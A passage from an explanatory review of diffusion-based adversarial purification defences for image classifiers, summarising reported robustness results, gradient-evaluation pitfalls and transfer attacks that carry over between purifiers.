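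Li and colleagues argue that purification is useful even at these levels because it works with an existing classifier and isn't tied to one kind of attack. Adversarial training requires retraining the classifier and often protects it only against attacks like those used in training. Their own purifier, ADBM, learns to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones. They report that it was 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure on average and did much better than adversarial training against unfamiliar attacks. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adjust the noise for each image, adding less to those that seem clean. They report gains in accuracy both with and without an attack.

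Not every purifier does as well under exact gradients. Du and colleagues tested one that cleans an image in 1,500 small steps guided by an energy function, a network that gives natural images low scores. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.8% under an attack using backward-only substitution, but 6.1% under one using exact gradients. Lee and Kim tested SODEF, which does not use a diffusion model. Its accuracy was 57.8% under an attack using the adjoint method but 49.3% with direct backpropagation, which is lower than the 53.7% for the classifier with no defence.

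Kassis and colleagues also dispute the claim about unfamiliar attacks. Cleaning tends to remove sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so they designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly across them. It left at most 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. The attack limits a score for visible difference instead of the change to each pixel, so these results aren't comparable with those at 8/255. But they show that the remaining 35% to 48% depends on which changes the attacker may make.

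Some new purifiers are still tested with approximate gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method in the same kind of test. Its attack fixes the purifier's random numbers, which helps the attacker, but uses backward-only substitution. DiffPure also kept about 80% under that approach, so the 69.1% doesn't show that the new purifier is stronger. *NADD* (2026) uses the surrogate process with 20 noise samples, which is a better test, though exact gradients might lower its results by a few more points.

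### An attack made on one purifier often works on others

An attacker may not need the gradient of the purifier in use. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues used one purifier to alter images, then tried them on eight others with no queries or adjustments. The first purifier uses DDIM, which runs a diffusion model in few steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They used PGD with gradients averaged over the noise. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that every system had classified correctly beforehand.

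Three of the eight targets were simple methods: two smoothing filters and JPEG compression. The other five used diffusion models, including DiffPure, MimicDiffusion and a purifier by Sun and colleagues. If the average weights all eight equally, the attack's success rate on the five diffusion purifiers must have averaged at least 68%, even if it always succeeded on the other three.

All the systems used the same classifier, and the attacker knew its parameters. An attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse. Wang and colleagues chose this design to study the purifiers alone. They argue that the shared classifier isn't enough to explain the result, because images made using weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. They also warn that switching at random between purifiers may give little protection, since one altered image can work against several.

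Someone testing a new purifier can also use attack images made on the DDIM purifier to check the gradient, much as transferred images exposed the problem with LS-PGA. If these images do more damage than an attack through the new purifier itself, the gradient may be wrong.
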